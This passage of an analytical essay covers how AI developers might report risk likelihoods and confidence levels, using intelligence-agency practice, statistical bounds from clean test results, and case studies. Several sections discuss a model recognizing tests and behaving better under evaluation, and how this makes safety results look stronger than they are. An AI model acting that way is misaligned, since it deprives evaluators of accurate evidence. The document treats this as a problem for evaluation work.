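AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do, not on the chance that it will cause harm. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold shows mainly that harm is possible and often omits outside conditions, such as who might attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0 percent on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework describes the size of a severe harm but sets no probability for it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't require numbers. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers may report a risk as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or as "unlikely" with a "high" impact.

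*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a capability threshold can contain a hidden decision about how much risk is acceptable. It recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 per year, for example, a cautious regulator might require a developer's highest plausible estimate, not just its best guess, to be below that figure.

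Khlaaf and Myers West raise the more basic objection that developers should not choose the limit at all. They think engineers should estimate the risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. They also criticize claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" for lacking a number. Labeling likelihoods doesn't settle who should set the limit, but whoever sets it will need an estimate in the same units to know whether a model meets it.

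Researchers have begun to build models that could produce such estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that breaks a concrete scenario into how often someone tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm follows. The modelers estimate the risk without AI from historical data, and experts then use benchmark results to judge how much a language model would change each part. A computer simulation combines the experts' uncertainty into a range for the total risk. Jackson and colleagues earlier proposed a different method for cyberattacks, which uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes linked by conditional probabilities, to calculate the chance that a threat crosses a set threshold.

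Such methods are attractive because an expert may have no useful intuition about a very small probability but a fair idea of how likely each step is. As a simplified example, suppose 10 groups a year try to make a biological weapon. Each has a 10 percent chance of getting the materials, then a 10 percent chance of making the agent, then a 1 percent chance of releasing it effectively. The chance of a successful attack is about 1 in 1,000 per year. If a model doubled the chance of success at two of the steps, that chance would rise to about 4 in 1,000.

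But errors multiply too, so if all four inputs were too low by a factor of three, the calculated expected number of successful attacks would be 81 times too low. The inputs may also depend on each other, since a group that is good at getting materials is probably better than average at the rest. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs that might be related and one with 10 has 45, yet most current models assume that the parameters are independent. Nuclear engineers have used similar methods since the 1970s, but they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues think this is much harder for AI systems, which people use for almost anything. A calculated figure for an AI catastrophe is therefore best given as a wide range, along with the assumptions that affect it most.

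### What clean test results can support

Tests can supply some of the inputs, such as how often a safeguard fails. Testers often report seeing no failures, and a short calculation shows how much that proves.

Let p be the chance of failure in a single trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and the usual upper bound is the value of p at which it would occur only 5 percent of the time:

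(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent, the bottom of the ICD 203 scale. After 3,000, it is about 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure, and matching the aviation standard of one in a billion would take 3 billion. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent for 300 trials. Any claim that something never happened should therefore include the number of trials. If Astra's clean record in OpenAI's infrastructure test came from 50 runs, the true rate could still be almost 6 percent.

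The bound applies to one trial, not to a year of use. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year against a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. A few years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the annual chance is low. Four such years, treated as four independent trials, would rule out only annual chances above about 53 percent.

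The "95 percent" describes the statistical method and is unrelated to an analyst's high, moderate or low confidence. The method also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers produced 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 originals, and all versions of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, they have run closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound is about 10 percent.

An even larger problem is that tests may not resemble real use. Suppose 3,000 clean trials represent 99 percent of a model's use, and nobody has tested the other 1 percent. The failure rate in the untested part could be as high as 100 percent, so the bound for all use is about 1.1 percent, eleven times the bound from the tests. More trials of the same kind would barely lower it. Attackers make this worse because they look for the untested part and then use it repeatedly.

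A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Experts at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held listed this among their concerns about benchmark data. A model that misbehaves in 2 percent of real cases, but recognizes 95 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those, would have about a 74 percent chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. Its developer would then report a bound of 1 percent, half the true rate. Only the roughly 15 tests that the model didn't recognize would be informative, and 15 tests without a failure support a bound of about 18 percent. If the model recognized every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

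A developer can still report the bound, as long as it states the conditions. For Model X, it could write: "The safeguards did not fail in 3,000 independent attempts by testers imitating novices. If real attempts are similar, this supports an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate per attempt. We did not test skilled attackers, and we don't know how often the model recognized the tests." The developer would have to make a separate judgment about the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, because that chance also depends on how many people try and what happens after a safeguard fails.

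## Setting the confidence level

The upper bound on Model X's failure rate doesn't show the gaps in the tests behind it, such as the lack of skilled attackers. A confidence level is supposed to convey such weaknesses in a word. US intelligence agencies have used "high", "moderate" and "low" for about two decades without agreeing on what the terms measure, so an AI developer that borrows them will have to define them itself.

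The National Intelligence Council wrote one of the earliest sets of definitions, which Treverton reprints from the 2007 estimate on Iran. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (Kantor, Egan and colleagues, 2017) collects definitions from the Coast Guard and the FBI as part of a study of how organizations should rate warnings about cyberattacks.

| Level | National Intelligence Council | Coast Guard | FBI |
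|---|---|---|---|
| High | High-quality information, or an issue that allows a solid judgment | Well-corroborated information from reliable sources, little potential for deception, no critical assumptions, strong inferences | High-quality information from several sources; new reporting would probably only refine the judgment |
| Moderate (the FBI uses "medium") | Credible and plausible information that lacks quality or corroboration | Partly corroborated information from good sources, some potential for deception, assumptions that may be critical, mixed inferences | Credible and plausible information that lacks quality or corroboration; new reporting could change the judgment substantially |
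| Low | Questionable, fragmented or poorly corroborated information, or serious concerns about the sources | Little or no corroboration, high potential for deception, critical assumptions, weak inferences | Questionable, fragmented or poorly corroborated information; the judgment is preliminary |

These definitions can lead to different confidence levels for the same evidence. Suppose an informant in Sylvania's cabinet, who has always been right before, reports that the order to invade has gone out, and nobody can confirm it. An analyst using the Council's definitions could call this high-quality information and choose "high", or point to the lack of corroboration and choose "moderate". An analyst using the FBI's definitions would have to choose "medium", because the top level requires several sources. Under the Coast Guard's definitions, the missing corroboration fits "low" and the small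 risk of deception fits "high", and there is no rule for combining them.

Counting sources may be a mistake, because their number is only a rough guide to how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that one decisive source can be enough for a sound judgment, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a criminal conviction.

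### Why the agencies have not agreed

Soon after the Iran estimate came out, Wheaton, in *Looking at the Fine Print*, tried to work out what "confidence" meant in it. The word might have meant how sure the analysts felt, but intelligence analysts know that people tend to feel surer as they collect more information, even after their accuracy has stopped improving. It might also have meant likelihood, as when a football fan is "highly confident" that his team will win, but the estimate had separate terms for that.

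Wheaton thought the closest match was a margin of error, like the "plus or minus 3 percent" in an opinion poll. High confidence would then mean that the true probability was close to the stated one. But many judgments in the estimate didn't state a probability. For example, the analysts judged with high confidence that Iran "will not be technically capable" of producing enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015, but gave no number to which a margin of error could apply. Wheaton concluded that he did not know what the agencies meant, and that they might not know either.

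The National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024, which covers events up to April 2019, describes much the same confusion. The argument continued after the 2013 guidance on separating the two labels and the 2015 revision of ICD 203. By late 2016 a working group was looking for better ways to convey uncertainty. The Council also hired a contractor to clarify what confidence levels represented, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018.

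According to the paper, the main difficulty is that the same factors affect both the likelihood and confidence labels. A clear photograph of massed troops raises the estimated likelihood of an invasion and gives the analyst a better basis for that estimate. The paper therefore calls the two labels "separate but not separable". In an internal online discussion, one analyst suspected that colleagues were trying to put "on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

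Washington Platt, an army general who wrote about intelligence in the 1950s, had earlier avoided some of this by using different words for different kinds of statement. He wanted analysts to give the reliability of facts, the precision of numbers and the probability of estimates. "Confidence" later came to cover parts of all three.

Analysts also appear to choose "moderate" for most products, and readers learn almost nothing from a label that rarely changes. The paper doesn't report how often analysts choose it or why, but the definitions make it easy, since "moderate" covers evidence that is neither excellent nor poor. It also seems the safest choice for an analyst's reputation, because nobody can accuse her of recklessness if she is wrong or timidity if she is right.

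The paper sets out four options:

1. Reinforce the levels by giving every agency the same criteria, after a trial that is allowed to fail.
2. Refine the levels by rebuilding the idea behind them, for instance because the definition leaves out some important aspect of certainty.
3. Replace them with another way to measure and convey uncertainty.
4. Do nothing.

Reinforcing the confidence levels makes sense only if the idea behind them is sound, and the paper suggests that it probably isn't. The agencies had dropped the statistical formulas that once gave "confidence" a precise meaning. The paper asks which option readers prefer and doesn't recommend one. An AI developer has fewer established habits to preserve, so it can refine the idea before it starts using the terms.

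### "Almost certain" with low confidence

One dispute shows why the meaning of "confidence" matters. According to the university paper, pairing "almost certainly" with "low confidence" is nonsensical. But in 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden gave President Bush nearly that combination. As Friedman and Zeckhauser recount from Hayden's memoir, US intelligence had found a nuclear reactor under construction at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden thought it was obviously part of a weapons program, but his analysts could find no plant to extract plutonium and no work on a weapon, so he told Bush he could report a weapons program only with low confidence. Bush had said he would strike first only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack.

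On the blog Arms Control Wonk, Jeffrey (2008) objected to a milder case, the judgment "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported weapons-usable material. He asked how evidence that deserves so little confidence could make anything probable. He also feared that officials would treat "low confidence" as permission to ignore the estimate.

The high odds may come from something other than evidence about the case. A doctor can tell a patient that she almost certainly does not have a rare disease simply because so few people have it. The odds are sound, but they aren't based on anything particular to this patient, and tests would give the doctor a much better basis for judgment. Hayden was probably reasoning in a similar way. A secret reactor in a country like Syria is very likely to be for weapons, whether or not anyone has found the rest of the program.

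If "confidence" means a margin of error, though, the paper is right. Suppose an analyst considers several possible values for the correct probability, and their weighted average is 95 percent. She can put at most a tenth of her weight on values of 50 percent or less, because any more would pull the average below 95. So she can't be almost certain and also think there's a good chance that the correct odds are even. The pairing therefore makes much more sense if confidence describes where the odds came from than if it describes how far off they might be.

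AI developers can rely on general background much less than doctors can. If ten small models have all failed at a task, an eleventh of the same size will probably fail too, even if nobody has tested it. But developers usually build each new flagship model to do things that earlier ones could not. Earlier models' failures are therefore weak grounds for saying the new one "almost certainly cannot" do a task, and the developer needs evidence about the new model itself.

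### Evidence, disagreement and what could still change

The IPCC deals with part of this problem by having authors consider the quality of the available information separately from how far experts agree, as Friedman and Zeckhauser describe its guidance. The two can differ, since climate scientists may run rigorous simulations and still get substantially different forecasts because they use different models or data. Separating the two would also work for AI, as these invented examples show.

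| | Experts mostly agree | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence** | A model wrote a working attack, and several outside teams reproduced it | Several careful trials of how much a model helps novices gave different results |
| **Weak evidence** | Employees of one company share a view about an ability that nobody has tested well | Researchers argue about whether future models will pursue goals of their own |

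Agreement based on weak evidence is easy to misread. Colleagues who have watched the same demonstrations and read the same internal messages may agree only because they share impressions, so counting them as independent experts exaggerates the support for their view.

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose dividing confidence into three parts. The first, reliability of available evidence, is how much a judgment rests on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. The second, range of reasonable opinion, is how widely informed people could differ about the right probability. The third, responsiveness to new information, is how much the analyst expects the estimate to move if she keeps investigating with the time and money available, and confidence is higher when she expects it to move less.

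The search for Osama bin Laden shows how the last two differ. When President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 percent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60 percent. When Obama asked why, Morell explained that the counterterrorism team had enjoyed a recent run of successes, whereas he had worked on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons and distrusted circumstantial evidence. Averaging the two figures would have hidden that explanation, which Morell later described as important to the decision.

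Responsiveness affected when Obama acted. In fall 2010 he told the agencies to look for other ways to learn who was in the compound. By spring 2011 they had run out of practical ideas, and every week of waiting gave the occupants another chance to leave or notice the surveillance. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that only this part of the uncertainty had changed much by the time Obama ordered the raid. At al-Kibar, by contrast, the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, so Bush could afford to keep collecting information. (Israel destroyed it later that year.)

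They also write that the evidence about al-Kibar was more reliable than the evidence about Abbottabad. This is hard to reconcile with Hayden's "low confidence", unless he meant only the wider weapons program. Even in a careful account, it is easy to lose track of which claim a confidence level applies to.

Dividing confidence into three parts is useful only if readers use them. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether 223 military officers and civilian officials at the National War College did so. Each participant read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The researchers varied the stated probability by 15 percentage points. They also varied the three parts of confidence: whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further work could change their assessment.

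All of these affected the answers, although the effect of reliable evidence on support for action narrowly missed statistical significance. Responsiveness had its largest effect on whether people wanted to wait for more information. On a seven-point scale, support for waiting averaged 5.2 when the analysts agreed but said their view could change, and 4.3 when they agreed and said it probably would not. When they disagreed and expected to learn little more, the average was 5.0. The officials seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to wait even when waiting was unlikely to resolve it.

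In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated three parts of their confidence on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time. For the 2016 presidential election, they tended to report good evidence and a stable view but also to think that reasonable people could disagree. The experiment shows that people without training can tell the parts apart, but not that their ratings were accurate. The officials were reacting to short, invented cases, so the size of the effects may not carry over to real decisions.

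### The same 10 percent, held in two ways

Responsiveness is the easiest part to quantify. Suppose two teams estimate that a safeguard fails in 10 percent of attempts. Each team can describe its uncertainty with a beta distribution, a curve over possible failure rates. The curve has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which act roughly like counts of failures and successes, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After new trials, each team adds the new failures to *a* and the new successes to *b*.

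Team A expresses its estimate as Beta(2, 18) and Team B as Beta(200, 1800). Both teams then watch the same 10 trials, in which the safeguard fails three times.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the trials | 2/20 = 10% | 200/2000 = 10% |
| Central 90% of the curve | about 2 to 23% | about 9 to 11% |
| Curve after 3 failures in 10 | Beta(5, 25) | Beta(203, 1807) |
| Estimate after the trials | 5/30 = about 17% | 203/2010 = about 10% |

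Under ICD 203, both teams would write "very unlikely" before and after the trials. But if the developer had promised not to release the model with a failure rate above 15 percent, Team A's estimate would now stop the release and Team B's would not. A manager who had known about the difference beforehand could have asked Team A to run more trials before she decided.

The teams can also work out in advance how much they expect to learn. With 10 trials, Team A's estimate will typically move by about 4 percentage points (one standard deviation) and Team B's by about 0.05 points. With 100 trials, the figures are about 6 and 0.15 points. If the release leaves no time for trials, neither estimate will move. This is why Friedman and Zeckhauser insist that responsiveness depends on the resources available.

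The curve does not show how reliable the evidence is, because Team A could have reached the same curve, with the same width and the same response to new trials, in different ways. It might have started with no opinion, which a flat curve, Beta(1, 1), can represent, and then seen 1 failure in 18 trials. Its estimate would then come entirely from the data. Or it might have run no trials and guessed 10 percent from experience with an older safeguard. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest measuring reliability by asking how different the judgment would be if the analyst had started with no opinion. The estimate would be unchanged in the first case but 50 percent in the second, where the team's assumptions account for the difference of 40 percentage points.

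Team B's narrow curve could also be misleading, because the formula assumes that every trial is relevant. Suppose Team B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the test is worthless, in which case the failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with an average of 50. Its overall estimate should then be 18 percent (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50), not 10.

Doubt about a test, like doubt about a safety case, affects both the likelihood and the confidence level. An author should first account for every known doubt in the likelihood, then use the confidence level to describe the basis for that estimate. Otherwise readers will not know whether to adjust the likelihood themselves.

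### Criteria for evidence about AI

The intelligence definitions mostly concern human sources, but several of their questions have counterparts in AI testing. For example, the Coast Guard asks about the potential for deception, and AI testers have to ask whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. A workable set of criteria might look like this.

| Criterion | Supports high confidence | Points to low confidence |
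|---|---|---|
| Validity of the test | The tasks closely resemble what the claim is about, and the model had not seen the answers | The test measures something only loosely related, such as quiz scores or staff opinion |
| Effort to draw out the ability | Skilled testers used good tools and plenty of time, and further effort stopped helping | Testers tried a few prompts with default settings |
| Awareness of testing | Testers checked for awareness, and behavior did not depend on it | Nobody checked, or the model behaved better when it recognized the test |
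| Replication | Another team or a different test gave a similar result | The result comes from one run of one test |
| Independence | The sources of evidence do not share the same likely errors or the same stake in the answer | All the evidence comes from one team, one set of prompts or one automated grader |
| Access | Reviewers could examine the model and the raw results | Reviewers saw only a summary |

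The criteria matter more for some claims than for others. One verified success is enough to show that a model can carry out an attack, so that claim can reach high confidence in an afternoon. It hardly matters whether the testers tried hard or the model knew it was in a test. Nearly all the criteria matter for a claim that the model can't carry out the attack, because a failure may have many causes other than inability, and such a claim may never reach high confidence.

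Effort is easiest to judge from its effect on the results. Suppose better tools raise a model's success rate from 5 to 20 percent in the first week of testing, and then to 22 percent in the second. Another week would probably add little. If the rate had instead reached 35 percent in the second week, the true limit could be far higher, and the testers should not yet be confident in any estimate of it. A developer can report these weekly gains without knowing the limit.

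Replication and independence are easy to confuse. A team might estimate a 30 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, then run two tests that each miss the ability 20 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If both tests find nothing and they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance falls to about 1.7 percent. If both rely on the same weak prompts and so miss the same models, the second test adds no information, and the chance falls only to about 7.9 percent.

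Kantor and colleagues found a related problem in cybersecurity, where an organization that receives two medium-confidence warnings about the same threat has to decide whether together they deserve more confidence or less. They found no general answer. The two warnings should reassure the reader if both analysts began alarmed and then relaxed a little, but should cause alarm if both began skeptical and then grew worried. They recommended that every report state whether it is original or passes on an earlier one. That would also help in AI, where three documents may cite the same benchmark result and look like three pieces of evidence.

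Two people can have different confidence in the same claim because one has access to more of the evidence. A developer's staff may have seen thousands of transcripts that an outside reader can't check, so the label should make clear whose confidence it is. An outside reviewer who has seen the transcripts can partly make up for the reader's lack of access if she says what she saw.

When combining the six ratings into a single level, a good rule is to count a weakness only if fixing it could plausibly move the likelihood enough to change the decision. For Model X, the lack of testing with skilled attackers would count heavily against a claim about all attackers, but not against one about novices. Averaging the ratings would be a mistake, since excellent replication can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing. Taking the lowest rating would be stricter, but almost every claim about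 a missing ability would then get "low", making the label as uninformative as a constant "moderate".

Criteria based on observable facts should also reduce the drift toward "moderate". A state cybersecurity expert told Kantor and colleagues that his office rates a warning "high" if analysis or several sources have confirmed it, "medium" if a single source detected it, and "low" if there is only suspicious activity. The rule is crude, but two people who apply it to the same warning will usually agree. A developer could also require anyone who chooses "moderate" to name one finding that would raise the level and one that would lower it. Or it could use four levels, so that none is in the middle, but its labels would then be harder to compare with other people's.

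### Right rating, weak evidence

Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research shows how these criteria would work in practice. Anthropic called the risk "very low" and thought that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" the necessary work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had had only that evidence.

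METR accepted Anthropic's likelihood but thought the report provided too weak a basis for it. METR had other grounds for its own view, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any major field. Labeling likelihood and confidence separately makes this verdict clear. With only one label, it sounds like a contradiction, and a headline could report it as either an endorsement or a rejection.

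METR mostly criticized the staff survey, objecting to its small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing response to one question as a "no". The small sample alone leaves a lot of doubt. Even if all 16 people in a random sample of staff answered "no", as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could have answered "yes", by the same kind of 95 percent bound that applies to clean test results.

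The survey's evidence also concerned a narrower question than the claim, a failure of validity that a larger survey would not have fixed. METR noted that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it, and that this could also contribute to the danger. The survey could have been perfectly accurate about full automation and still have missed that possibility.

On the six criteria, the evidence in the February report probably deserves "low" confidence. It relied mainly on the opinions of a few employees of the company making the claim. METR's evaluations added a different method and an outside evaluator. The lack of public reports adds less, because a company that had automated its research might well keep quiet about it. METR's executive summary does not describe how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's abilities or whether the model recognized the tests.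 A reader with only that summary might therefore raise the confidence level to "moderate" but no higher. METR, which also saw non-public material, could reasonably be more confident.

The case also somewhat supports the university paper's warning about extreme odds and weak evidence. METR said that the report's evidence alone would probably have led it to a different conclusion about the risk. It did not suggest that Anthropic keep "very low" and add "low confidence". A developer that still wants to say "very low" on weak evidence should explain what else supports that rating.

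METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning of progress. A better survey would probably have taken a few weeks at most, so Anthropic could have collected information that might have changed its judgment with little effort. A decision-maker would have wanted to know that before relying on the rating.

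## Writing the two labels so that readers keep them apart

Readers can easily merge the likelihood and confidence labels. The simplest form that complies with ICD 203 gives the likelihood and its range in one sentence, then the confidence level and the reasons for it in the next. The author then explains what evidence would change either label. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with the probability yardstick for likelihood and a separate "Analytical Confidence Rating" and statement.

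The part about new evidence takes the most thought, because a finding can change one label and not the other. For example, more trials of a safeguard may strengthen the evidence for an estimated failure rate without changing the estimate. If someone then discovers a new way to trick the model, the estimate should go up, and confidence may go down because the testers had missed it.

ODNI's standards also require analysts to explain what happens to a judgment if one of its assumptions is wrong, and how the judgment differs from earlier ones. If Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 had included the second explanation, readers would have known whether "low but still not negligible" was a higher rating than February's or only looser wording.

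### How readers interpret a confidence level

Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "high confidence" in the 2002 estimate on Iraq could have meant that a judgment had a 90 percent chance of being true, or that most analysts agreed the chance was about 60 percent. Pairing a likelihood label with a confidence label removes this ambiguity only if readers use each label for its own purpose.

In theory, lower confidence should widen the range of probabilities a reader considers but leave its middle about where it was, as with the two teams that both put a safeguard's failure rate at 10 percent.

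Readers don't seem to keep the two labels apart. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) ran two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Analysts and laypeople confused probability with confidence. The confidence terms shifted their estimates more than they changed the width of the ranges around those estimates. This is the best evidence that readers treat confidence as a kind of probability, presumably lowering the odds when confidence is low. The analysts' training evidently didn't prevent the mistake, though 41 is a small sample.

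Many participants also interpreted the likelihood words inconsistently. When Irwin and Mandel asked for best estimates and upper and lower bounds at different points in the experiment, about a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely". Most participants in both groups found numbers more informative than words, although the analysts were about equally split on which they preferred.

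Lowering the odds is reasonable if the analyst chose "likely" without allowing for the weakness of her evidence. If she did allow for it, a reader who lowers the odds counts the same doubt twice. An author could try to prevent this by adding, "This estimate already allows for these doubts." That seems worth doing, but it is an untested suggestion.

For safety claims, the wording determines whether this mistake makes a reader more or less careful. Suppose a developer writes, with low confidence, that a safeguard has a 90 percent chance of holding. A reader who lowers the figure to 80 percent because confidence is low will be more careful. If the developer instead writes that the safeguard has a 10 percent chance of failing, a reader who lowers that figure to 5 percent will be less careful, even though weak evidence is a reason for caution. Developers often write about the chance of something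 bad, so their worst-supported claims could look the most reassuring.

### Whether separate sentences help

ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a likelihood label and a confidence label in the same sentence, a rule that came from readers' complaints. The university paper that ODNI released cites one such complaint from October 2014, in feedback on intelligence about the Russia-Ukraine crisis. The complaints are good evidence that combining the labels in one sentence confused readers, but they don't show that using two sentences would confuse them less.

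Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested several other remedies. Participants read analysts' judgments about three overseas military operations, estimated the probabilities, and indicated whether they would approve or delay each operation. In the first two experiments, with 275 and 796 participants, Duke compared four formats:

- probability and confidence phrases in the text, with no scale
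- the same phrases with a standard scale of probability words
- the same phrases with a scale whose ranges changed with the level of confidence
- a probability phrase followed in the text by a range that changed in the same way

The standard scale and the range in the text helped participants interpret the probability phrases, but no format helped them interpret confidence. Their ranges were not the right width for the stated confidence level, and their decisions about the operations did not properly reflect that level. This is discouraging because the last two formats were designed to show in numbers what the confidence level meant.

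Explaining the analyst's uncertainty was the only thing that helped. In a third experiment with 510 participants, Duke found that people's approval of the operation matched the confidence level more closely when they were told the source of the uncertainty. This improved their decisions but may not have improved their numerical estimates. Even so, it is a good argument for always giving the reasons for a "low confidence" label.

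None of the formats Duke tested shows whether separate sentences work better than one. Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment on national security officials doesn't show this either, because every participant saw the probability in one sentence and the information about confidence in the next. The officials also never gave their own probability estimates. Some of them may have read "little reliable evidence" as lower odds and become less willing to act for that reason.

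Their answers suggest they did more than that, because different parts of confidence affected different answers. The prospect of learning more mainly affected whether they wanted to wait, while the reliability of the evidence mattered most when they judged how hard a decision would be to defend in public.

The benefit of separate sentences therefore seems to be an assumption. It is sensible, because "low confidence" can't appear to modify "likely" when the two are in different sentences, and separating them takes no extra work. But the experiments give more support to putting numbers beside the likelihood and reasons beside the confidence level.

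Authors should also keep the word "confident" out of the likelihood sentence. "We are 90 percent confident that the safeguard will hold," for example, states a likelihood in the language of confidence. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* describes studies in which people completed sentences that began with either confidence or likelihood wording. Confidence wording tended to make them think about what someone knows, while likelihood wording tended to make them think about chance.

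Some practitioners would change the labels. Jeremy Levin, in RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), proposes separating the probability that analysts communicate from their "analytic certainty", which they would work out by mapping the argument behind a judgment. In one of his examples, an analyst says a man is unlikely to attend a party because he generally avoids them, then adds that she doesn't yet know who invited him or how many guests to expect. The reader now knows what to find out next, even though she hasn't given a confidence level.

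### The odds on bin Laden

The debate over Osama bin Laden's hiding place shows what can happen when advisers convey likelihood and confidence together. In March 2011, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that they had found him at 95 percent, and Michael Morell put it at 60. Most of President Obama's other advisers said about 80 percent, and a few said 40 or even 30. Obama reportedly complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

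*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) argues that the estimates supported a higher figure than Obama's. It uses the example of two urns, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80 percent. Someone who can't tell the urns apart has a 60 percent chance of drawing a red marble, the average of the two. By the same reasoning, if estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent are equally believable, the combined estimate is 69 percent. On the ICD 203 scale, 69 percent is "likely", while Obama's figure is a "roughly even chance".

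The lowest estimate also deserved less weight because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the evidence. The average of the other three is 78 percent.

According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the advisers' different figures conveyed odds and ambiguity at the same time. The advisers' disagreement was a reason for lower confidence in any single figure, but Obama seems to have let it lower his estimate of the odds. People often say 50/50 when a question is complicated. They also shade their estimates toward caution, giving a lower figure for the chance that a raid will find its target but a higher one for the chance of a terrorist attack.

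Friedman and Zeckhauser think caution should affect the decision, not the estimate. If an AI tester raises her estimate of a failure rate from 5 to 10 percent to be safe, and her manager then doubles it for the same reason, the company will act on 20 percent even though nobody believed the rate was that high.

The word "confidence" added to the confusion. Mark Bowden, whose account of the meeting Friedman and Zeckhauser use, wrote that most people put their "confidence level" at about 80 percent, but he evidently meant likelihood.

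Averaging works only when everyone has seen the same evidence, as Morell said they had. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example in which it fails. Two analysts start with a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 percent. The combined estimate should be higher than either. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the arms imports multiply the starting odds by about 8.1 and the exercises multiply them by about 12.7, which gives odds of about 5.4 to 1, or 84 percent. If two AI testing teams have found different warning signs, an average of their estimates would likewise be far too low.

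It isn't clear how much harm the confusion did at Abbottabad. The story comes from journalists' accounts of private meetings, and "50/50" may have been Obama's way of saying that the intelligence couldn't settle the question. He ordered the raid anyway. But his advisers could have given him something easier to use:

"There is about a 70 percent chance (likely) that bin Laden is in the compound. We have moderate confidence in this estimate. We have all seen the same evidence, but our individual estimates range from 40 to 95 percent because we disagree about how much to trust circumstantial evidence. We don't expect to learn much more by waiting."

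A single author can create the same confusion by giving a wide range. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "between 40 and 80 percent" should lead to the same decision as "60 percent" unless the reader knows that some part of the range is more believable. An author who widens the range to express doubt is using the likelihood sentence to report her confidence. If her best estimate isn't near the middle of the range, she should state that estimate.

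### The CIA's judgment on the origin of COVID-19

In January 2025 the CIA announced that it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. The agency had previously declined to choose between the two. It added that both explanations remained plausible and that it would keep evaluating new information.

The main sentence combined a confidence level with a comparison of likelihoods, which ICD 203 appears to forbid, and it used no term from the official scale. If there are only two possible explanations, "more likely" could mean a 51 percent chance or a 95 percent chance. Many readers probably took "low confidence" to mean that the chance was close to 51 percent. They may have been right, but they couldn't have known that from the CIA's wording.

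Some officials ignored the confidence level. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the CIA's conclusion that a lab leak was the most plausible explanation and said the most important thing now was to make China pay. He summarized the ranking fairly accurately, but he went straight from a weakly supported judgment to a demand for punishment. In April the White House published a web page that drew on more than the CIA's judgment, but its title called a lab leak the "true origins" of COVID-19 without any qualification.

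These officials made the opposite mistake to the one in the experiments. They left out the low confidence and kept the conclusion they already favored, rather than letting low confidence reduce the odds. Putting the labels in separate sentences, as ICD 203 requires, would not have stopped them. It may even make selective quotation easier, because a politician can quote the first sentence and drop the second. This is a reason to repeat both labels wherever a judgment appears in summary.

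The confidence level was also not very informative by itself. In 2021 four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council had judged a natural origin more likely, also with low confidence. A policymaker comparing the two judgments would have needed to know the basis for each and what evidence could settle the question.

### A safety claim in two drafts

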